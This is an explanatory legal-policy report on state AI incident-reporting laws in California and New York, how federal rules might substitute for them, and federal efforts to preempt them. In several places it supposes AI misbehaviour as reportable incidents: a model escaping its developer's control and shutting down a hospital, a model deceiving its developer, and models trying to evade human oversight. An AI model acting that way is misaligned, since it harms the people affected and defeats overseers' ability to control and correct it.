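New York's original RAISE Act had no such clause. Governor Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace its whole text with California's, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). She and Assemblymember Alex Bores, the bill's sponsor, agreed to adopt much of California's text but keep several of New York's provisions. The 2026 amendment added the federal clause as part of California's text. It also added the duty to send copies, which California's version lacks.

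### Older versions in data-breach laws

State laws on data breaches have long had similar clauses. These laws require companies to notify people when someone steals their personal information, and many of these companies also have federal duties. Hospitals and health insurers must follow the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), and banks must follow rules under the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, a financial-privacy law.

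States have given those federal rules different amounts of weight:

- **California:** Under section 1798.82 of the Civil Code, a health provider or insurer that fully meets the federal rules on what a breach notice must contain counts as meeting the state's rules on content. It must still comply with the rest of the section, including the state's deadline.
- **Virginia:** Under section 18.2-186.6 of the state code, a financial institution whose notification procedures follow the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act and its guidelines counts as complying with the state's breach-notification section.
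- **New York:** Under section 899-aa of the General Business Law, a company that has notified the affected people under certain federal rules does not have to notify them again, but it must still notify state authorities.

New York's breach law also requires a HIPAA-covered organization that reports a breach to the US Secretary of Health and Human Services to notify the state Attorney General within five business days. The RAISE Act's duty to send copies is similar but doesn't allow that delay. Both rules give the state its own notice without duplicating the federal process.

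The data-breach clauses name federal rules that already existed, so companies could use them at once. SB 53 and the RAISE Act instead describe what a suitable federal law would look like and leave the choice to an agency, so their clauses have no effect until that agency acts.

The data-breach clauses also deal mainly with notices to the public. A customer who has received one letter about a stolen card number gains little from a second. But an emergency agency may need to act on the report itself, and a report to a federal agency does not help Cal OES unless someone passes it on.

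### How the EU treats codes and standards

Article 55(2) of the AI Act works differently. It lets a provider rely on the Code of Practice to show that it complies with Article 55, but the Code does not replace that duty. The provider's incident reports still go to the AI Office rather than to a different government.

The provision lets providers use the Code as evidence until the EU publishes a harmonized standard, which is a technical standard that European standards bodies draft at the Commission's request. Complying with a harmonized standard has a stronger effect, because it creates a presumption that the provider meets the law "to the extent that those standards cover those obligations". This wording avoids the ambiguity in the US clauses, since a standard that didn't cover incident reporting would create no presumption about it.

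In the EU, a provider that does not follow the Code or a harmonized standard can show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means. A California developer that has declared its intent to follow a designated federal document has no such defense under the clause, because failing to meet that document's standards is itself a violation. The developer could withdraw its declaration, but that would not clearly excuse an earlier breach.

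### What the states gain and lose

The clause's main benefit to companies is fewer reports. If a binding federal reporting rule existed but no state had designated it, the developer in the hypothetical hospital incident would have to notify the AI Office, the federal agency, Cal OES, DFS and two authorities in Illinois. If all three states designated the rule, the developer would notify the AI Office and the federal agency and send DFS a copy. That would cut the recipients from six to three and leave only two different reports to write.

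Letting a single federal report satisfy the state duty could also improve safety. In the first days after an incident, the people who understand it best are the ones trying to stop it, and each additional form takes some of their time. A single report would also reduce the risk of inconsistent accounts.

The states would keep more power than if federal law displaced theirs. They would decide whether the federal rule was good enough, could withdraw their approval if it weakened, and could penalize large developers that broke it. The power to penalize would matter most if a federal agency adopted a strong rule and then stopped enforcing it.

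California, however, could lose the information it needs to use that power. If reports go only to the federal government, the Attorney General may not know that a developer missed a deadline or left out an incident. The OpenAI investigation showed that the facts can be hard to obtain afterwards, even with a subpoena.

Losing direct notice is also a problem for Cal OES, which may have less time to warn hospitals or utilities if it learns of an incident from a federal agency or the news. SB 53 does not give Cal OES a right to demand the federal report.

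The states would also depend on how federal agencies write and apply their rules. An agency could interpret its definition narrowly, grant a company more time or change its guidance, and Cal OES would then have to decide whether the rule still qualified. Cal OES could withdraw its approval but not correct the rule. It is unclear whether California could still treat a report as late if a federal agency had given the developer an extra week.

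New York's duty to send copies resolves the strongest of these objections and adds little work, since a developer that has written a federal report can send it to a second address in minutes. The copies give DFS early notice and the evidence to check whether the developer met the federal deadline. They would not help with incidents that the federal definition left out, so DFS would still need to apply the equivalence test strictly.

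Cal OES probably could not add the same duty by regulation, because meeting the federal standard is already enough under SB 53. The California legislature would have to amend the statute. In the meantime, Cal OES might learn of some incidents through New York, if DFS chose to forward its copies.

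## Whether any federal rule qualifies today

As of early December 2026, no federal measure appears to meet the states' tests. The closest candidates are a voluntary accord between the White House and six AI companies, two arrangements for testing models before release, and a pending rule on cyber incidents at critical-infrastructure companies. Only the cyber rule clearly sets standards for reporting incidents, and most of the incidents it covers are not ones the states require developers to report. Developers should therefore plan to report directly to California and, from 1 January 2027, to New York.

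### Whether a state has designated one

Cal OES does not appear to have designated a federal document or proposed to do so. In May 2026, Cal OES's web page on SB 53 directed developers to the state's own portal and did not mention a federal alternative. A formal proposal would appear in the California Regulatory Notice Register, the state's weekly list of proposed regulations.

The situation at DFS is less clear. An early designation would be surprising, because New York's reporting duty has not begun and the office that will administer it is new, but DFS could already have proposed one. New York publishes proposed rules in its State Register and normally allows at least 60 days for comment, so a rule proposed after the first days of November could not be in force on 1 January under the usual procedure. If California's 45-day comment period began on 7 December, it would last until late January.

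### How the candidates compare

On the available evidence, no candidate passes both of the states' tests: equivalent reporting standards and an aim of addressing catastrophic risk.

| Measure | Incidents to report | Deadline and recipient | Legal force | Aimed at catastrophic risk? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | None to the government | No deadline; the company's own board committee receives internal reports | Voluntary | Largely |
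| June 2026 framework for access before release | None known | None known | Voluntary | In part |
| Testing agreements with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation | None known | None known | Agreements with individual companies | In part |
| Federal cyber-incident rule (CIRCIA) | Serious cyber incidents and ransom payments | 72 hours and 24 hours; the federal cybersecurity agency | Binding once it takes effect | No |

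### The White House Accord

President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), the two-page document creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves.

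The Accord commits each company to four "layers of controls and audits", which Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) describes in detail:

- **Internal controls:** the company monitors its models for dangerous capabilities, such as help with cyberattacks or biological and chemical threats, and ensures that they do not hack other systems.
- **An internal team:** staff check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
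- **An external auditor:** an independent auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
- **A board committee:** independent directors receive reports from the internal teams and the auditor.

None of these layers involves telling a government about an incident. If the Accord had applied in July 2026, its first layer would have covered the Hugging Face breach, but OpenAI would have had to inform only its own directors, with no deadline.

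The companies have since agreed on dates for carrying out the Accord. By 31 December 2026, each is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls, according to Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to hold a meeting of the board committee. These are one-off dates for setting up oversight, not deadlines for reporting incidents. Stan notes that the pledges are still voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

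Even if a company's January standards required staff to alert the government to an incident within a day, Cal OES could not designate them, because a company's internal rules are not a federal law, regulation or guidance document. The signatories acknowledged that it might eventually make sense to turn the four layers into law. If Congress did so without adding anything, the statute would fail the states' first test because it would contain no reporting duty.

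The Accord's purpose fits better. It mentions cyber, biological and chemical threats, which are among those in the states' definition of catastrophic risk, and its controls are meant to detect and reduce them.

### Access and testing before release

On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an executive order calling for a voluntary framework under which companies give the government early access to advanced models. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) advises developers to prepare for classified benchmarking and a government access period of up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any authority to create licensing or permitting requirements for AI models, according to Alston & Bird's *New executive order promotes AI innovation while strengthening cybersecurity defenses*.

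The White House said on 3 August that the framework was final, but did not release the document or disclose the testing metrics or start date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). On 9 September, a coalition of advocates asked the president to publish the framework (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*). It was still unpublished when CBS News ran *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* that month.

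*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the tests measure models' hacking abilities, so the framework may well pass the purpose test as a way to "assess" one kind of catastrophic risk. But from what is known of the framework, government testers examine a model before the public can use it. Their results are therefore not incident reports, which describe something that has already gone wrong, possibly months after release.

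The confidential text might contain a clause on incidents, but a state would struggle to designate it. California agencies must generally make available any document that a regulation incorporates, so that the public can comment on it and companies know what they must do. Cal OES could not easily explain why a secret deadline was equivalent to its own, and a court would be reluctant to uphold a fine for missing one.

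The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US Commerce Department body formerly called the AI Safety Institute, has separate agreements with individual companies. In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to share early versions of their models so the Center could assess the models' capabilities and security, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. The Center already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank report covering events up to June 2026.

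Both accounts describe testing before release but mention no duty to report incidents. The agreements may include one, since a company that shares an unreleased model might well promise to tell the Center about problems with it. But an agreement between an agency and one company is not, in ordinary language, a law, a regulation or guidance. It also would not suit a state that wanted one rule for the whole industry, since the five companies that CSIS lists do not include Meta, for example.

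### The federal cyber-incident rule

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) is the only candidate with real reporting deadlines. It will require certain organizations to report to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) within 72 hours of reasonably believing that a qualifying incident has occurred, and within 24 hours of paying a ransom. The privacy-law blog Byte Back (2026) points out that CISA cannot change these deadlines by regulation because the statute sets them.

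The duty has not begun because the final rule is late. CISA published a proposal in April 2024, missed the statutory deadline of October 2025, and at one point planned to finish in May 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *CISA delays cyber incident reporting rule for critical infrastructure*. CISA sent the rule to the White House for review on 1 October 2026. The review was still pending on 10 November, and only federal civilian agencies had to report incidents to CISA (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*).

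The draft final text is not public. *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* (2026), by the law firm Wiley Rein, lists the rule's scope, including which companies and incidents it covers, among the issues worth raising with the White House. The act applies to organizations in 16 critical-infrastructure sectors, including information technology, so the rule could cover some AI developers, but nobody outside the government can yet be sure which.

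#### Why the right deadline is not enough

CIRCIA's 72-hour deadline matches New York's and is much shorter than California's 15 days. Both 72-hour periods can start with a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, but they apply to different events.

Under CIRCIA, the organization that experiences a cyber incident must report it. If a frontier model escaped its developer's control and shut down an American hospital covered by the rule, the hospital would have to report to CISA. The developer would probably have to report only if the incident also seriously affected its own systems. The state laws, by contrast, require the developer to report the loss of control if someone is hurt.

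CIRCIA also leaves out catastrophes that do not involve a cyber incident. It would not require a report to CISA if a model helped someone release a biological weapon, or if a model deceived its developer without disrupting or exposing any computer system. CIRCIA's 24-hour deadline is for reporting ransom payments, whereas the states' is for warning an authority about imminent danger to people.

CIRCIA is broader than the state laws in one respect. If it covers AI developers, a serious theft of model weights could be reportable even if it injured nobody. These reports would give the federal government useful information but would not make up for the categories of incident that CIRCIA leaves out.

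CIRCIA would probably fail the purpose test as well. Congress passed it to improve the security of critical infrastructure, and CISA uses incident reports to identify attack campaigns and warn potential targets. The states define catastrophic risk by the model's contribution to it, whereas CIRCIA applies the same way whether or not the attacker used AI. One could still argue that the rule helps to "detect" catastrophic risk, because some of the reported attacks could involve frontier models and cause enormous damage.

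#### CIRCIA's own exception

CIRCIA's exception for substantially similar reports also requires CISA and the other agency to have an agreement to share them. A report to Cal OES or DFS would not count, because the exception covers only reports to federal agencies.

Companies asked CISA to align its rule more closely with federal, state and industry requirements, according to Covington's *CISA town halls signal key cyber rule changes ahead* (2026). CISA promised to coordinate with other authorities but did not commit to revisiting the "substantially similar" standard, and Covington expects any alignment to be limited. The National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, was more optimistic, saying "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the rule to existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026).

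Even a generous federal exception would only allow another report to replace one to CISA. The states decide when a federal report can replace one to them, so a developer whose incident met both the federal and state definitions would still have to report twice.

Cal OES could not satisfy SB 53's conditions by combining CIRCIA's deadline with the Accord's focus on AI risks. It may designate more than one document, but the statute, as Counsel Stack reproduces it, applies the conditions to "the law, regulation, or guidance document", so each document must meet both conditions by itself.

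### Whether a voluntary commitment is a "guidance document"

If the White House and the companies added a reporting deadline to the Accord, Cal OES would have to decide whether a voluntary commitment can be a federal guidance document, a term SB 53 does not define.

A voluntary guide to incident reporting from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation would almost certainly qualify as guidance. It would not need legal force, because SB 53 accepts non-binding standards.

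The harder problem is that the Accord is a promise by six named companies. Federal agencies have long followed a 2007 bulletin from the White House Office of Management and Budget, which defines guidance as an agency's statement of general applicability that sets out a policy or interprets the law. The Accord does not apply generally, and the president, who signed it, is not an "agency" in the usual legal sense.

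A California court would not have to follow the federal definition when interpreting a California statute. It could reason that the legislature wanted to avoid duplicate reports and cared more about the content of a federal standard than its form. That argument is reasonable but not strong, because the legislature listed three kinds of document and did not include agreements. Congress, by contrast, wrote CIRCIA's exception to cover reports that a company owes under a "law, regulation, or contract".

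A federal agency could easily remove the doubt by publishing the same terms as guidance for all frontier developers. Cal OES would then only have to decide whether the terms met the two tests.

### If a signatory broke a designated promise

In a hypothetical case, the revised Accord calls for companies to tell the White House about any critical safety incident within 10 days and to warn an appropriate authority of imminent danger within 24 hours, and Cal OES designates the Accord. A large frontier developer that has signed the Accord discovers a reportable incident and tells nobody for 20 days.

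The federal government could criticize the company but not fine it. What California could do would depend on whether the company had declared to Cal OES that it would follow the Accord:

- **If it had,** missing the 10-day deadline would violate SB 53 and expose the company to a state penalty, even though the Accord was voluntary.
- **If it had not,** breaking the Accord would have no consequence under SB 53. But the ordinary 15-day duty would still apply, and the company would have missed that deadline too.

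The declaration therefore matters more than the signature. Even a developer that had never signed the Accord could use the federal route.

Other promises in the Accord could become enforceable in the same way. If Cal OES designated the whole document, a company that had made the declaration but failed to hire an auditor would arguably break California law. A promise to "aim" to hold a board meeting would be hard to enforce, however, because a company could keep it without holding the meeting.

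This might discourage the White House and the companies from agreeing to anything precise. An administration that wants AI firms to police themselves would give California's Attorney General the power to penalize them for breaking their promises. The companies could avoid that risk by not making the declaration, but they would have to keep reporting to the state.

### What a qualifying federal rule would contain

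A federal rule does not have to copy the state laws exactly, but the closer it came, the easier it would be for a state to accept. A rule that would satisfy both California and New York with little room for argument would have these features:

- **Incidents:** all four categories in the state definition, including deception that has not yet caused harm.
- **Developers and models:** every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, and models in internal use as well as those on sale.
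- **Deadline:** New York's 72 hours, with the same starting point. California alone would accept 15 days.
- **Emergencies:** the states' 24-hour warning about imminent danger.
- **Contents:** the four items that both states ask for.
- **Purpose:** an explicit aim of assessing, detecting or mitigating catastrophic risk from frontier models.
- **Form:** a published law, regulation or guidance document.

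The rule would need to name a federal recipient but not a state one. To qualify in Illinois, it would also have to meet the state's audit condition. The Accord's external auditor checks safety controls rather than reports to the government.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation could create such a rule without waiting for Congress, where several AI bills are pending. It could publish voluntary guidance with these terms, taking most of the wording from the state laws.

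## Federal efforts to override state AI laws

Congress has not overridden any state's duty to report AI incidents, and the president cannot do so by order. Developers must therefore still meet California's 15-day deadline and, from 1 January 2027, the 72-hour deadlines in New York and Illinois. In December 2025, President Trump told federal agencies to challenge state AI laws, and several proposals in Congress since mid-2025 would have ended or suspended the state deadlines. The three main bills before Congress in December 2026 would instead leave stricter state duties in place.

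### The executive order of December 2025

Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), on 11 December 2025. Its aim is a "minimally burdensome national standard" for AI, and it directs federal officials to act against the most onerous state laws until Congress passes one. The law firm Ropes & Gray, in *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push* (2026), groups the order's methods into lawsuits against state laws and regulatory steps to limit them. Four parts of the order bear on incident reporting:

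- **Lawsuits:** the US Attorney General must set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws.
- **A list of onerous laws:** the Secretary of Commerce must publish an evaluation of state AI laws. It must identify any that may force developers to "disclose or report information" in an unconstitutional way.
- **Funding conditions:** states with laws on the list are to lose access to part of the remaining federal broadband money, as far as federal law allows. Other agencies must consider making grants depend on a state's promise not to enforce its AI law.
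- **A federal reporting standard:** the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone, radio and cable services, must open a proceeding on whether to adopt a reporting and disclosure standard for AI models. The standard would override conflicting state laws.

The order does not name SB 53 or the RAISE Act. The only state law it describes is Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. When the order was issued, Governor Hochul had not yet signed the RAISE Act, and SB 53 was three weeks from taking effect.

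Most of this work was late. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-market legal group, found in June that only the Justice Department had met its deadline.

| Part of the order | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Litigation task force | 10 January 2026 | The Justice Department created it on 9 January |
| List of onerous state laws | 11 March 2026 | Commerce had not published it by June |
| Notice on broadband funding | 11 March 2026 | Commerce had not published it by June |
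| FCC proceeding on a reporting standard | 90 days after Commerce publishes the list | The 90 days cannot start without the list |

If the list appears, it may well include New York's RAISE Act. In February 2026, Representatives Gabe Evans and Nick Langworthy asked the Commerce Secretary to include both that act and Colorado's law, S&P Global Market Intelligence reported.

It is unclear whether anyone has asked a court to strike down the reporting duty in SB 53 or the RAISE Act. Developers would still have to comply during a lawsuit unless a court blocked the duty.

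### Why an order cannot displace a state deadline

Under the US Constitution, federal law prevails over state law. Federal law here means the Constitution, treaties, federal statutes, and regulations that agencies make with powers Congress has given them. An executive order mainly instructs federal officials. It can't cancel a duty that a California statute places on a private company unless another federal law gives the president that power. The law firm ZwillGen also concluded, in *Trump Executive Order Targets State AI Laws* (2025), that state AI laws remain enforceable unless a court or Congress acts.

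Commerce's list would have no direct effect on developers either. If it included SB 53, a developer that discovered a critical safety incident the next day would still have 15 days to tell Cal OES.

The grant conditions come closer to suspending a state deadline. A state that accepted them would sign a binding agreement not to enforce its AI law while the grant lasted. The duty to report would remain law, but the state's Attorney General could not penalize a company for ignoring it. A state could refuse the money and keep enforcing. Agencies can attach only conditions that Congress has authorized. Congress created the broadband program in 2021 to extend internet access, before any state had a frontier AI law.

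#### What authority the FCC would need

The fourth part of the order has the most potential, because a valid FCC regulation could displace a state deadline. But the Supreme Court held in *Louisiana Public Service Commission v. FCC* (1986) that the agency can override state law only within the authority Congress has delegated to it, so the FCC would first have to show that Congress had given it power over AI developers. The FCC's main statute covers communication by wire and radio. People use AI models over the internet, but they also reach banks and newspapers that way, and the FCC does not regulate those.

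Recent court decisions make the agency's task harder. In *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019), a federal appeals court rejected the FCC's attempt to ban all state net-neutrality rules because the agency had given up the authority over broadband it needed to do so. Under *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), judges decide for themselves what an ambiguous statute means instead of deferring to an agency's reasonable interpretation.

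The order also asks the FCC only to consider "whether to adopt" a standard, and any standard it adopted would override only state laws that conflicted with it. If the standard covered the same incidents as the state laws and required equally fast reports, Cal OES or DFS could instead designate it as an acceptable substitute.

### How a court might test a deadline

The task force can rely on any legal ground the Attorney General thinks suitable. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) expected it to argue that state laws interfere with interstate commerce or conflict with existing federal regulations. The order's reference to unconstitutional reporting duties suggests a third argument, based on freedom of speech.

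#### Conflict with federal law

Federal law can displace a state law even if Congress never mentions the states. Courts look for a conflict, which exists if a company cannot obey both laws or if the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve.

Different deadlines rarely make it impossible to obey both federal and state law. If a federal law allowed 15 days and New York allowed 72 hours, a developer could meet both deadlines by filing everything within 72 hours. It could not obey both laws if the federal one prohibited it from telling anyone but a federal agency about the incident, for example because the details were classified.

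Whether a shorter state deadline obstructs a federal one depends on why Congress chose the longer period. If Congress allowed 15 days so that engineers could contain an incident before anyone wrote reports, New York's 72-hour deadline would undermine that choice. If Congress only wanted the federal government to learn of incidents within 15 days, an earlier report to New York would not interfere with that goal.

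The Supreme Court has ruled both ways on whether federal rules block claims under state or local law. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), it held that a federal rule that deliberately gave carmakers a choice of safety devices barred a claim under local law that a car should have had an airbag. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), it treated federal drug-labeling rules as a minimum and let a patient sue over a warning that regulators had approved.

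For now, the argument has little to work with, because there is no general federal deadline for the state ones to obstruct.

#### Interstate commerce

The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce between the states, and courts infer from this that states may not unduly burden that commerce, even when Congress has not acted. This rule, called the dormant Commerce Clause, mainly targets state laws that favor local businesses. SB 53 and the RAISE Act do not favor local businesses, because each sets the same deadlines for a developer in Texas as for one in San Francisco or Manhattan.

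A court can also strike down a law that treats in-state and out-of-state companies alike if its burden on interstate commerce clearly exceeds its local benefits. That would be difficult to show for a report with four short items, which is a small burden compared with the expense of training a frontier model. Companies can also comply with both states' deadlines, since a company that meets New York's will usually have met California's.

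SB 53 is more open to the objection that it regulates conduct in other states, because it has no geographical limit. A developer with no office or customers in California could object to reporting a death in Ohio to Cal OES. The Supreme Court weakened this argument in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), when it rejected a challenge to California's ban on pork from tightly confined pigs, most of which were raised in other states. But that ban applied to pork sold in California, so a developer that sold nothing there would have a stronger case than the pork producers did. The leading AI companies could not make this argument because they sell in California.

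#### Compelled speech

The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to restrict it. Courts are more tolerant of laws that require businesses to disclose plain facts about their products, and companies routinely report accidents and side effects to regulators.

Three of the four items in a state report are factual: the date, a short description and whether the incident involved internal use. The fourth, why the event qualifies, requires more judgment. A developer reporting deception has to state that its model's behavior showed a materially increased catastrophic risk, which the developer may doubt.

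Two decisions by the federal appeals court that covers California would help a challenger. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the court blocked a requirement that social media companies report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), it blocked a requirement that online businesses assess how their services might expose children to harmful material. Those assessments went to the state, not the public, which suggests that a court can block a reporting requirement even when the reports are kept from public view.

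However, both cases involved opinions about controversial speech, unlike a report that a model broke into a hospital network. The length of the deadline would also matter little. A company with 72 hours to report would have less time to check its facts than one with 15 days, but it would have to answer the same questions. If a court objected to the item about why an event qualifies, it could strike it and leave the rest of the duty, including the deadline, in force.

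### What Congress has considered

Congress does not face most of these obstacles. It has broad power over interstate commerce and can expressly displace state reporting duties, whether or not it replaces them.

#### The moratorium and the White House recommendations

The first serious attempt to override state AI laws was a budget bill that the House of Representatives passed in May 2025. It would have stopped states for ten years from enforcing most laws regulating AI, without creating federal rules to replace them. The Senate's version tied the moratorium to federal broadband money, but on 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Under the House version, California and New York could still have passed their frontier AI laws, but they could not have enforced the reporting deadlines until 2035.

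The White House made its own recommendations to Congress in March 2026. Under the December order, two presidential advisers had to propose a uniform federal framework that would override conflicting state laws. The proposal had to leave in place otherwise lawful state rules on child safety, most aspects of data centers and the government's use of AI. Incident reporting was not among these exceptions. The recommendations could not change any state deadline unless Congress enacted them.

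#### The Obernolte–Trahan draft

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

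The draft included a federal reporting duty with California's time limits. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*, a developer would have to report a critical safety incident to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury. State attorneys general could choose to receive the reports too. Fines could reach $1 million per day, whereas California's limit is $1 million per violation.

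In return, states would lose the power to enforce laws "specifically targeting the development of AI models" for three years. They could still enforce laws on the use or deployment of AI and laws that apply to everyone. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* also describes the override as focused on model development.

That wording leaves some doubt about whether the draft would override state rules on incident reporting. New York could argue that a duty to report a death caused by a model on the market concerns deployment, so its 72-hour deadline would still apply. The argument would be much weaker for a model that deceived its developer during training. Since the draft had its own reporting duty with a different deadline, its sponsors probably meant to replace the state ones. If so, New York would have had to wait up to 15 days for reports that its own law requires within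 72 hours, and would have received a copy only if its Attorney General had asked for one.

According to the summary, only the override would expire after three years. The state duties would then resume without new legislation, because federal preemption suspends a state law rather than repealing it. Developers would then owe reports under both systems unless the states designated the federal rule.

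#### The FRONTIER Act as introduced in July

On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI announced the Hugging Face breach, Obernolte, Trahan and four other members introduced the frontier-model parts of their draft as a separate bill, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The post also reported that the FRONTIER Act had cut the ordinary reporting deadline from 15 days to 72 hours, the same as New York's.

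The sponsors had narrowed the override after seven weeks of comments. Public Knowledge, a consumer-advocacy group that had opposed the June draft, endorsed the bill, according to Capitol Releases. But the narrower override covered incident reporting more clearly than the broad one had. It barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers regarding transparency about catastrophic risk, independent audits and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of the laws the override targeted.

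The word "new" could have caused litigation. California might have argued that its duty, in force since January, was not new. New York's duty had not yet begun, so the state could have made the same argument only by counting from the date its governor signed the law. A court would probably have given some weight to the sponsors' evident wish to cover all three statutes, but they expressed that wish in a summary, not in the text of the law.

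The bill might have produced more reports than the laws it would have displaced. According to the summary, its definition of a critical safety incident includes theft of model weights and loss of control, even if no one is hurt. If the full text matches the summary, the bill would have required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face breach. It would then have replaced New York's 72-hour reporting duty, which did not cover the breach, with a federal one that did.

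#### The Senate draft and a separate reporting bill

In September 2026, Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would override state AI laws, according to a Reuters account relayed by Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. The bill would also require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks and let the government block unsafe models. The senators had published no text, so the scope of the override and any deadline for reporting incidents remained unknown. By October, the bill seemed far from agreement. Hashim and Irwin (2026) wrote in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* that some Democrats nonetheless feared Republicans would push through a bill of their choice between the November elections and the new Congress.

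Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, has proposed the AI Incident Reporting Act, which deals only with reporting. Companies would have seven days after discovering certain dangerous incidents to notify the Commerce Department, which would have to tell Congress about the most serious threats within 48 hours, according to PYMNTS. The incidents companies would have to report include models trying to evade human oversight. The bill is the only one of the group that sets a deadline for the government to pass a warning on.

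#### The three bills current in December

By December, the main proposals no longer tried to displace stricter state laws. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, call this "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". They compare three bills, each of which would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models:

- **The revised FRONTIER Act**, from Trahan, is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte has not formally joined it.
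- **The MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require government approval before a company released an advanced model. Schiff announced it on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service.
- **The SAFE AI Act**, from Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Maloy is the only Republican sponsor of any of the three.

The SAFE AI Act would also require incident reporting, but *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) does not give a deadline.

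The table compares the proposals. "None known" means that no incident deadline is apparent from the published accounts.

| Proposal | Federal incident deadline | Effect on the states' 24-hour, 72-hour and 15-day duties |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, removed July 2025 | None | House version: unenforceable for ten years |
| White House recommendations, March 2026 | None known | No effect without a statute |
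| Obernolte–Trahan draft, June 2026 | 15 days; 24 hours if danger is imminent | All three probably suspended for three years |
| FRONTIER Act as introduced, July 2026 | 72 hours, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* | All three probably displaced |
| Thune–Cruz–Klobuchar draft, September 2026 | None known | Probably displaced, depending on the text |
| AI Incident Reporting Act (Moran) | 7 days from discovery | No override known |
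| Revised FRONTIER Act | None known | Remain where stricter than the federal duty |
| MONITOR Act | None known | Remain where stricter than the federal duty |
| SAFE AI Act | None known; reporting required | Remain where stricter than the federal duty |

"Stricter" will need a definition if one of the last three becomes law. If the federal deadline were 72 hours, California's 15-day deadline would be more lenient, but California's duty might still cover incidents that the federal one didn't. The final text would have to specify whether a state duty survives as a whole or only where it is stricter.

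None of these bills is likely to affect New York's start date. Any that have not passed will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them in the new Congress, which Democrats will control.

### What each approach would do to one incident

Suppose Congress passes a law that uses the states' definition of an incident and requires a report to the Commerce Department within seven days. At noon on Monday 1 March 2027, a developer discovers that it has lost control of a model and that someone has been injured. The danger is over, so no 24-hour deadline applies. The due dates depend on how the federal law treats state law:

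| Recipient | Full override | Federal minimum | Deemed compliance, if only California designates the federal law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department | 8 March | 8 March | 8 March |
| New York's DFS | No report | 4 March, noon | 4 March, noon |
| Illinois's emergency agency and Attorney General | No report | 4 March, noon | 4 March, noon |
| California's Cal OES | No report | 16 March | No report, if the developer has declared that it will follow the federal law |

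A full federal override would end all the state deadlines. The developer would have four more days to report an incident than New York and Illinois now allow, and the states would learn of it only if the federal government told them or the federal statute gave them access to reports.

Under a federal minimum, the Commerce Department would get a report it would not otherwise receive, and the states would lose nothing. The developer would have to file one more report than under the state laws alone. It could send all the reports by noon on 4 March, but the law would not require that.

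Deemed compliance is a middle option, in which a state accepts a federal report in place of its own. California could accept a seven-day federal deadline because it is shorter than the state's own 15 days, but New York would have good reason to refuse. California would give up its own report but could still penalize a large developer that missed the federal deadline.

States can keep a role in enforcement even under a full override. The June draft and the July bill would both have let state attorneys general receive federal incident reports on request. The July bill would also have let those who opted in sue for penalties. California would have lost its own deadline but gained the power to enforce a federal one. It would also have gained a right to see the federal reports, which SB 53's deemed-compliance clause does not provide.

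### A gap between the state and federal duties

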